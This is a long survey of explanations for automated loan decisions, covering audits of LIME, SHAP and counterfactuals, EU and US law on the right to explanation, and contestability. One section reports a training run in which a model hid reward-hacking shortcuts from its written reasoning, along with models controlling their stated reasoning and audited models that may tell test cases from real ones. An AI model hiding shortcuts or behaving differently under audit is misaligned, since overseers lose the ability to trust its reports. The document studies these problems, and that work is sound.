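The region a local explanation covers usually shrinks as the number of features grows. Suppose an explanation applies only to people who resemble the applicant in ten independent features, and one person in five is similar enough on each. The explanation then covers about one person in 9.8 million ($5^{10}$), so the auditor would need nearly a billion applicants to find 100 whom it covers.

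The provider can't always avoid this by choosing larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which all cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model classifies the middle sphere differently from the other two. They consider explanations that combine a ball around the case being explained with a straight boundary inside it, as gradient methods do. For a case on the outer sphere, any such explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases, where $d$ is the number of features. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a straight boundary to separate them, and a small ball contains hardly any cases. With 20 features, that maximum share is about one case in 1.2 billion.

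Real credit data isn't arranged on nested spheres, so real explanations may cover more people than this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors can be audited on tables with few features. But they conclude that a group of users, or a charity acting for them, can never guarantee that explanations of complex models with many features are trustworthy.

That conclusion is about guarantees for the explanations as a whole. A group of users may still catch a provider in a specific lie, because one incoherent pair refutes a rule that allows no exceptions. The bounds also describe the worst case, and an auditor may do better with a particular lender. But passing the audit wouldn't prove much either, because, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out, explanations can match the model's decisions in their regions and still mislead people in other ways. For example, "high debt and an address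 outside P" is a perfectly accurate anchor for the loan refusal, but it doesn't reveal that someone with high debt can get a loan in P.

### When the auditor has the model

An auditor who can run the model can generate 1,000 cases inside the region an explanation covers and count how often the explanation is wrong. This gives an error rate with a margin of error of about three percentage points, however small the region is, without waiting for real applicants to fall inside it.

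However, the generated cases are artificial, and a disguised model might distinguish them from real ones. An auditor who can only submit files should use real ones where possible and compare the model's answers on artificial files with those on similar real ones, as Carmichael and Scheirer do. An auditor with the code and parameters can also look for a component that separates real files from artificial ones, though this may be hard to find in a large model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest giving auditors access to the full model or even the training data, but leave open exactly what an auditor needs.

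The provider could also supply evidence that its explanation is correct. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention work by Bassan and Katz (2023) on explanations that come with a proof that they match the model. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest adapting existing cryptographic methods that let customers check whether a remote computer did the work reported. Neither method helps if the provider supplies a different model from the one that refused the applicant, so the auditor also needs records that link the decision to the model.

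### Reasons that language models state

A language model that assesses a loan application may write out its reasoning before it answers, and the lender could pass this text on to the applicant. Like SHAP values, the text may leave out what determined the answer. It is not strictly a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes it before the decision and no separate procedure is involved.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

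*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26% during the run. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

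Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts. Google knew otherwise because it had examined the solutions separately, which the recipient of an explanation usually can't do.

Models may also be able to control what they write without any such accident. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning on request, but not that it hides anything in normal use.

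Written reasoning may also be getting less complete. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar weakening in several properties that let people oversee AI systems.

A tester could change only the postcode in a loan application and see whether the decision changes while the stated reasons still don't mention the postcode. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester would have to run both versions of the application many times. A refused applicant can't run this test because they have only one decision and one set of reasons.

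## What the law requires an explanation to do

A refused applicant who wants to know more than the lender chooses to tell has to rely on the law. The European Union has three laws that entitle people to an explanation of some automated decisions, and the United States entitles people refused credit to specific reasons. None of these laws mentions LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals, so whether an explanation produced by these methods is enough depends on how courts and regulators interpret general words such as "meaningful" and "specific".

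### Who has to explain a score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

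A lender could avoid these duties if a credit agency calculated the score and the lender only acted on it. The lender might not know how the score was calculated, and the agency could say that it had not refused anyone credit. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The court did not settle what information the agency then has to give.

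The GDPR still does little for people when a human decides their case with some help from a model. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) makes this point about courts, where AI usually assists judges rather than replacing them. A loan officer's decision may also fall outside Article 22 if the officer weighs the model's score against other evidence and sometimes overrides it.

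### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU addressed what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The agency sent CK a score that contradicted that assessment, showing very good credit standing, and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her more information. The agency sent nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act.

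CK challenged that decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

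The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own. The company must give the explanation even if its model is complicated. The CJEU added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

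This last remark describes what is nearly a counterfactual explanation, and lenders will probably quote it as approval of the method. But the CJEU left the national court to decide whether such an explanation is sufficient, and didn't say which change to report when several would have changed the result. The company must also make clear which data it used, and some counterfactuals don't. The table applies a literal reading of these requirements to the refused loan.

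| What the lender tells the applicant | Which data the model used | The rule it actually applied |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, closest cases only | Debt and postcode; income looks unused | Only for nearly identical applications |
| SHAP values | All three features | Not shown |
| "With low debt, approved" | Debt only | One change that reverses the refusal |
| Both counterfactuals | Debt and postcode | Both such changes, but not the need for a steady income |
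| "We approve a steady income with low debt or an address in P" | All three features | Stated in full |

The single counterfactual about debt is true and easy to understand, but on this reading it does badly because it omits the postcode. The SHAP values include every feature, but most people can hardly understand a list of fractions, and the twin model produced the same list with a different rule. Conditional SHAP could even include a feature that the model never used. The lender could meet the standard with the sentence in the last row. No such sentence exists for a model with thousands of interacting terms, where the lender might come closest with a list of the data used, a plain account of the main criteria and several counterfactuals.

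The CJEU derived its standard from the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. An explanation that shows a rejected applicant how to qualify next time, but hides a ground for contesting the current refusal, helps with recourse but does not fulfil that purpose.

Some national courts had required less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes an Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling that a company had to disclose only the general weights its system gives to factors, not their role in the individual case. That position is hard to defend since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires the explanation to cover the result as well as the mechanism.

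### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The lender in the loan example therefore can't withhold the postcode just by declaring its model confidential.

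The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. An authority that holds many files could search them for incoherent pairs, which a single applicant can't do. The judgment does not entitle applicants themselves to everything they would need to verify an explanation. It does give CK a right to an explanation of the difference between the score she received and the one that led to the refusal, which she could ask for only because the agency had contradicted itself.

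### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has given people who apply for consumer loans a more specific right to an explanation. The right applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer may ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They may also express their point of view and request a review.

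"Logic" is as vague in the Directive as in the GDPR. Górski lists readings that range from a bare notice that the lender used AI to the mathematical formula, and treats the similarly worded GDPR as an important guide to the Directive. If courts follow the CJEU's standard, the results in the table also apply to the Directive. The words "effects on the decision" add a further requirement. SHAP and counterfactuals describe how features affect the model's output, but not how that output affected the decision, for example whether the loan officer could have approved the loan despite a low score.

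Article 18 also requires the information a lender uses to be relevant and accurate, to concern income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", and to be necessary and proportionate to the loan. An address does not obviously qualify. An applicant who learns that the lender used their postcode could argue that it had no right to do so, but an applicant who is told only about debt, which is clearly a financial circumstance, would have no reason to raise the point.

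### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses.

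Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 covers systems that only assist a human. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the Act's recitals call for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights, much as the CJEU says of the GDPR. A LIME, SHAP or counterfactual output could supply some of the "main elements of the decision", but it does not describe the system's role. A rejected job applicant would need to know whether the software ranked the candidates for a recruiter or removed the application before anybody read it, and only a description of the procedure can show that.

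Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. The words "to the extent" leave some doubt about this, since the Directive doesn't expressly require an explanation of the system's role. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of Article 86 with the GDPR, finds that Article 86 complements the GDPR right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls the right to explanation essential for accountability, enforcement and redress.

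It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in June 2026 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 moved the main compliance deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says only that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, and Article 86 belongs to the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not to the requirements for high-risk systems. Postponing those requirements doesn't by itself postpone the right to an explanation, but an employer who receives a request before December 2027 may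 well argue that it does.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American law requires less explanation but is more definite about what a refusal notice must contain. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, even when the lender can't follow the model it used. A lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

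The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to relate to factors that the scoring system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable without adding that the period was too short.

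The commentary accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Another uses the average for those who only just passed. On a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, SHAP reports exactly the shortfall from the average for all applicants. SHAP is therefore a natural extension of an accepted method to models that are not simple sums. However, a scorecard has no interactions between factors, and the commentary's methods do not specify how to divide the effect of an interaction among the factors involved.

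In the loan example, SHAP assigns −7/24 each to high debt and the address. If the lender uses the marginal version and compares the applicant only with the three approved combinations, each gets −1/2. Both features are principal reasons either way, so a notice that mentioned only debt would break the rule. A single counterfactual isn't enough either. But the lender could comply by writing "level of debt" and "place of residence", without revealing that an applicant with the same debt and an address in P would have been approved.

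An explanation that satisfies one law may fail another. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derive separate sets of requirements for explanation methods from European and German law on data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability.

### Why an explanation cannot settle a discrimination claim

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) tested the insights from post-hoc methods against the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They conclude that the methods are often useful but that nobody should rely on them alone to guarantee fair outcomes. A lender accused of discrimination might do so, for example, by offering its explanations as a defence because none of them mentions ethnicity or sex.

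Discrimination can be indirect. EU law prohibits an apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever uses it can justify it. Suppose that 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in postcode P, and that both groups have the same distribution of incomes and debts. If a loan model approves half the applicants in P and a quarter of those elsewhere, it approves 45% of the first group and 30% of the second.

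No local explanation of a refusal contains either percentage. Even a perfectly faithful one shows only that the address mattered to this applicant's refusal. A court would need the approval rates of both groups, and then evidence from outside the model on whether the postcode predicts repayment well enough to justify its use. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the article, post-hoc methods are not designed to show whether groups receive equal outcomes. Some are also unstable or unfaithful, so they can't demonstrate the absence of discrimination.

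A counterfactual showing that a lender's model would have approved a man with the same file as a rejected woman is good evidence of direct discrimination, provided somebody can confirm it by running the model. Such an explanation can help her start a claim, but the lack of one doesn't refute her claim.

### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies formally but the consumer learns nothing they can act on. The methods grew out of developers' needs, and lawyers who saw their output in earlier studies were unsure what to make of it. Górski compares banks to courts. A judge isn't expected to justify a verdict by describing which neurons fired, and a judge who consults an expert can't just report the expert's decision. Similarly, a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to just cite the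 score. It should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

The evidence about lawyers is only indirectly relevant to loans, because some of it comes from texts in which software had marked the most important words. A more serious problem with Górski's proposal is that a good justification need not be the real reason. "High debt makes repayment less likely" would justify this refusal well, even though the model approves people with a steady income and the same debt if they live in P. Górski suggests that language models could write such justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, but warns that they sometimes present false information as fact. A misleading argument written fluently would be harder to detect than a misleading list of SHAP values. The CJEU requires lenders to explain the principles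 "actually applied", so a lender can add a justification to a faithful explanation but can't substitute one for it.

Legal experts who examined such explanations in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) gave them mixed reviews. They found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they helped people exercise their rights. The study could not establish that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on how far an explanation complied were closely connected to whether it would help someone exercise those rights, which is also the CJEU's test.

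The best defence of post-hoc explanations is that the law calls for a simplification, and a simplification can be true. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of a driver whose engine died because they forgot to press the clutch pedal. That explanation is genuine, even though it omits nearly everything about how the engine works. "With low debt, the model would have approved" is genuine in the same sense, and the CJEU ruled that a full technical description would not be adequate. An explanation therefore isn't legally defective just because it is simpler than the model. The defence is weaker when the provider chooses what to leave out. If a mechanic had fitted a faulty part that also contributed to the stall, an explanation that mentioned only the clutch would be true, but the driver could reasonably object to it.

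## Whether an explanation lets a person contest a decision

The Court of Justice expects an explanation to help people contest an automated decision, and contesting a decision takes more than understanding it. To get the refusal reversed, the loan applicant needs a reason to think it was wrong and evidence that would persuade the lender or someone who can overrule the lender.

### Explanations that clash with common sense

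An explanation might give a person a reason to contest a decision by revealing a rule that makes no sense. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that an explanation only describes how a model behaves, so people have to use what they already know to judge whether the model should behave that way.

One example is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors would recognise this as a mistake. The asthma patients in the records had done better because they went to hospital sooner and got faster, more focused treatment. A patient whom the model classed as low-risk because of asthma would have good reason to object.

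Selbst and Barocas also show why such clear cases are unusual. If the model had linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link. An old credit-scoring system gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, but only 30 or 27 if they had lived there for between six months and about three and a half years. They did not get 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. The points alone don't show whether this was an error or a real pattern among borrowers.

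People are also good at finding a story that fits a model's behavior. While writing about the classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal was pictured against snow. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Machine learning is often valuable because it finds patterns that nobody expected, so they don't consider intuition a satisfying way to judge a model.

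### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that even a correct intuition would not be enough. They judge a lender by its own aims, so the applicant doesn't have to dispute the policy of lending only to people who will repay. For an applicant $i$ with true features $x$ and recorded features $\tilde{x}$, they distinguish three decisions, where 1 means "approve":

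$$d^*(i) = y, \qquad d(x) = \mathbf{1}[\,p(x) > \tau\,], \qquad \hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \mathbf{1}[\,\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau\,]$$

The normatively correct decision, $d^*$, is to approve exactly those applicants who would repay ($y = 1$). The epistemically correct decision, $d$, is the one the applicant's features justify, given the true probability of repayment $p$ and the risk the lender accepts. The actual decision, $\hat{d}$, depends on the model's estimate and the data in the applicant's file. If 40% of people with certain features would repay and the lender's threshold is 50%, refusing all of them is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for the 40% who would have repaid.

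Freiesleben and colleagues then describe four levels at which someone can challenge a decision.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would repay | Facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one this person's features justify | Wrong feature values; equally good models that disagree |
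| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for someone with similar features | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone with similar features | A LIME coefficient that clashes with a correct intuition |

Only the first two levels give the lender a reason to reverse this refusal. Nearly every model makes some errors, so the other two provide little information about the applicant.

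### Why a clash shows only an error nearby

A counterfactual can conflict with the continuity intuition that people with almost identical files should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues test this with a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, where the true probability of repayment is exactly $x$. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 should approve everyone above 0.5. Its model instead estimates the probability as $2x$ below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ above it, so it approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows two people the model rejects.

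| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $x$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40, refuse | 0.40, refuse |
| A close counterfactual | 0.26, approve | 0.74, approve |
| True probability of repayment | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Epistemically correct decision | refuse | approve |

Both applicants learn that the model would have approved a neighbour only 0.06 away, and each can rightly say that their file and the neighbour's deserve the same decision. But only the second applicant should have got the loan. In the first case, the model's mistake is approving the neighbour, so correcting it would not help the applicant.

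If such a small difference between applicants shouldn't change the decision, then exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, which is more specific than knowing there is an error somewhere. But small differences must sometimes change the decision. Even a perfect lender with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse someone at 0.49 and approve someone at 0.51, so some people will always have a close counterfactual that isn't evidence of an error.

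A LIME explanation can conflict with a monotonicity intuition, such as that a higher income should never make repayment less likely. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient and fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong, but these errors may not affect any decision. Suppose the estimated probability of repayment falls from 0.40 to 0.30 as income rises, while the true probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, every refusal is still correct. If LIME fits the model poorly, the negative sign may not come from the model.

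Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree with no depth limit on the German Credit data. They found that it refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The tree was right about only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. The inconsistency is good evidence against the tree, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid.

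Anchors can conflict with intuitions about what justifies a decision, such as the rule that a steady income is enough for a loan. The anchor "high debt and outside P" shows that the lender refuses some people with a steady income. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that, if the rule is correct, the model decides wrongly for somebody nearby. But if the rule were correct, refusing this applicant would be wrong, and that would be clear without an anchor. In their counterexample, the decision is correct only because the person falls outside the rule. The applicant's main difficulty is proving that the rule is correct, and an anchor provides no evidence about that.

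### Equally good models that disagree

Model multiplicity gives the applicant a ground for contesting the refusal that doesn't depend on intuition. Suppose the lender could have used a second model that approves everyone with a steady income. Its decisions differ from the original model's only for people with a steady income, high debt and an address outside P. If exactly half of them repay, the two models are equally accurate, and the applicant was refused only because the lender happened to choose the original. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes such cases with a phrase from earlier work, a "crisis of justifiability".

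To measure the disagreement about one person, Freiesleben and colleagues would train many models by the same process, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If a share $q$ of these models approves the applicant and the rest refuse, a model picked at random is wrong about the applicant with probability

$$\Pr(\hat{d} \neq d) \;\ge\; \min(q,\, 1-q)$$

Only one of the two decisions is correct, so every model that gives the other is wrong. If 30 of 100 models approve and 70 deny, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

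However, that is the chance of refusal before the lender picks a model, not the chance that the resulting refusal is wrong. If refusing the applicant is correct, the 30 models that approve are mistaken. Disagreement among the models therefore shows that the outcome was partly arbitrary, but not that it was wrong. It is still a good reason for a person to review the case, and unlike a clash with intuition, it concerns this applicant rather than a neighbour.

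Published measurements suggest that such disagreement is common. On the COMPAS data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models was chosen. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement among 78 models they built to predict reoffending in Catalonia and tested on 1,881 people released from prison in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

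Most of the disagreement in Catalonia concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that disagreement was limited partly because they required every model to lower a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation and to have similar error rates across groups. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that multiplicity can disproportionately affect marginalised people.

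A lender can feasibly estimate how much models disagree about one applicant by retraining a few hundred of them. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure this disagreement with the conflict ratio, the minority share of the models' decisions. They tested the method on artificial data in which half the cases were coin tosses. Training 200 models on resampled versions of the data gave a good approximation, while 10,000 models trained on identical data missed much of the conflict. A lender that varied only the model's settings could therefore report less disagreement than there is. However, the study included any model within ten percentage points of the best accuracy, and a lender could fairly object that a model ten points worse is not equally good.

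They recommend giving the conflict ratio to the organisation that uses the system. Freiesleben and colleagues want the decision subject to have it too.

Singh and Castillo propose a "built-in appeal" that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, so that people don't need to complain. This policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% under single models built mainly for accuracy. The share of reoffenders missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%. Similarly, a lender that approved applicants whenever any good model did would wrongly refuse fewer people but have more defaults. The case for the policy is weaker in lending, because Singh and Castillo rely on the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the defendant.

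### Wrong records and missing facts

Incorrect feature values are the easiest ground for contesting a decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose file lists a debt they have already repaid. If the applicant can prove the error and the model approves the corrected file, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The applicant needs to see the recorded data and have the model run again, which takes the lender little effort. How many refusals this would reverse depends on how often files contain errors that change the decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues give no figure for that.

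A decision can also be wrong because the model leaves out a relevant fact. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts, and the loan applicant might show a signed contract for a house sale that will clear the debt. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They prove that if a lender had perfect probability estimates, using extra features would not, on average, increase the number of normatively wrong decisions it makes.

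The proof assumes that the lender has the extra features for everyone and knows how much weight to give them. Real applicants submit only the facts that help them, and the lender has no model of how much weight to give a house sale. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the result will often be a negotiation. They think hearing such evidence matters most when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is very uncertain.

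Stewart offers some indirect evidence from 120 resolved legal cases about algorithmic decisions that access to facts matters in real disputes. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least partial access to evidence, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. In one successful case, an American regulator examined a hiring system's decisions across many applicants and found that it filtered out people over 55.

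These figures don't show that access caused the success. Stewart coded the cases alone and counted access as partial whenever plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that. Stewart also expects strong selection effects, because many disputes never reach a court. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because American law shields platforms from liability.

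### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person it affects receives information that can support a demand to revoke it. A statement of the uncertainty in the model's output could count, so an explanation isn't required. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong.

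They ask how well counterfactuals meet this standard when a decision is discriminatory, when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person, and when the data contain an error.

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to support a challenge. In other cases, the person must also establish further facts. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill jobs because of personality tests. His case depended on the counterfactual that better test results would have got him an interview, but he also had to establish that his illness explained the results and was irrelevant to the work. A counterfactual about his work experience would not have helped him, even if it were equally true.

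Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A woman who isn't white might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but get an interview if both were different. With ten yes-or-no features that an employer shouldn't use, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Huang and Grote imagine an unusual patient, Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, his risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. If he knows enough medicine to see this, he can use the counterfactual to identify which part of the prediction to contest. His diagnosis would then be what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

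Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find data errors. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would discover the error if the counterfactual named a ratio she already meets, but not if it mentioned only her savings. Showing her the file is simpler and more reliable. Selbst and Barocas noted that the only example Wachter and colleagues gave of a counterfactual helping someone contest a decision involved inaccurate or missing data.

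As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know the model and the field. In the loan example, one question about an address in P would reveal what the lender's explanation about debt left out. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people test changed inputs, as does Stewart.

The number of questions has to be limited because the answers reveal information about the model and possibly about the people in its training data. Seven questions would reveal the entire small loan model. Case workers also cost money. People who understand a model can game it, and Huang and Grote expect this gaming to benefit those who are already privileged.

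Selbst and Barocas worry that letting people experiment with a complicated model could "placate" them more than it informs them, because they would infer a simple rule from a few answers. That danger is real for anyone who wants to understand the whole model, since 20 yes-or-no features allow over a million possible files. It matters less to someone with a specific suspicion about the postcode, who doesn't need to know the rest of the rule. But that person still needs some assurance that the answers come from the same model that made the decision.

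### When a challenge should succeed

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make a lender reverse a decision according to its own principles, while Huang and Grote ask what entitles a person to a review even if the lender would rather avoid one. A counterfactual that is too weak to justify a reversal can therefore still be good enough to justify a review. Both applicants in the table above might get a review, and the reviewer would then have to find out which of them the model had misjudged. The drawback is that lenders would have to review many correct refusals.

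The two accounts also treat the postcode differently. If people in P repay more often, the refusal may be epistemically correct, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections such as discrimination. Huang and Grote hold that a counterfactual about a feature the lender has no right to use can be grounds for a challenge, however accurate the model is. Their account suits this applicant better because the most doubtful part of the refusal is the use of the postcode at all.

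*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) argues that to contest a decision, people need a way to lodge an objection and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation. It cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those who appealed had trouble with the process, such as getting no instructions or no reply.

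### Checking the file and trying again

A local explanation can still help an applicant decide what to check first. "With low debt, you would have got the loan" is a good reason to check the recorded debts, and the check takes only a few minutes, so little is lost if the record is right. But the explanation can't replace access to the whole file, because the error may be in a field it doesn't mention, such as the address.

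Local explanations are better suited to recourse. Even a true counterfactual is good advice only under certain conditions, most of which Huang and Grote discuss:

- The applicant can make the change in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. "If you were three years younger" is useless.
- The change doesn't spoil another feature. An applicant who clears the debt by selling the car they drive to work may lose their steady income.
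- The original decision was sound and the explanation is faithful to the model.
- The lender still applies the same rule when the applicant returns.

Freiesleben and colleagues add that recourse should change the outcome as well as the decision, so that the applicant both gets the loan and repays it. A change that only improves the score would leave the lender with a bad loan and the applicant with a debt they can't repay.

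The hardest of these to check is whether changing one feature will make another worse. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues (2021) to recommend actions instead of counterfactuals, taking into account how each action would affect the other features. This requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which is much harder to obtain than a counterfactual.

Selbst and Barocas object that recourse leaves the rule unquestioned and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the system's designers to the people it affects. The loan applicant might spend two years paying off a debt that the lender would have ignored if the applicant had lived in P.

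## Explainability as a means to better decisions

A local explanation may do little to help an applicant contest a loan refusal, but there could be other reasons to demand one. It might help a loan officer notice the model's mistakes, or enable someone to answer for them. Debates about these benefits often conflate two questions: whether explanations are valuable in themselves or only for their effects, and whether they are required or merely desirable.

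### Value and requirement

Even if explanations are only a means to something else, it doesn't follow that a lender may do without them. Fire exits are valuable only for their effects, yet building codes require them. Conversely, a city does nothing wrong by building a plain courthouse, even if a beautiful one would be valuable in itself.

A means becomes a requirement if people must achieve the end it serves, it helps to achieve that end, and nothing else would work equally well. Most critics of requiring explanations accept that lenders and hospitals must avoid wrong and discriminatory decisions, but they doubt that explanations help much or think that something else would work equally well.

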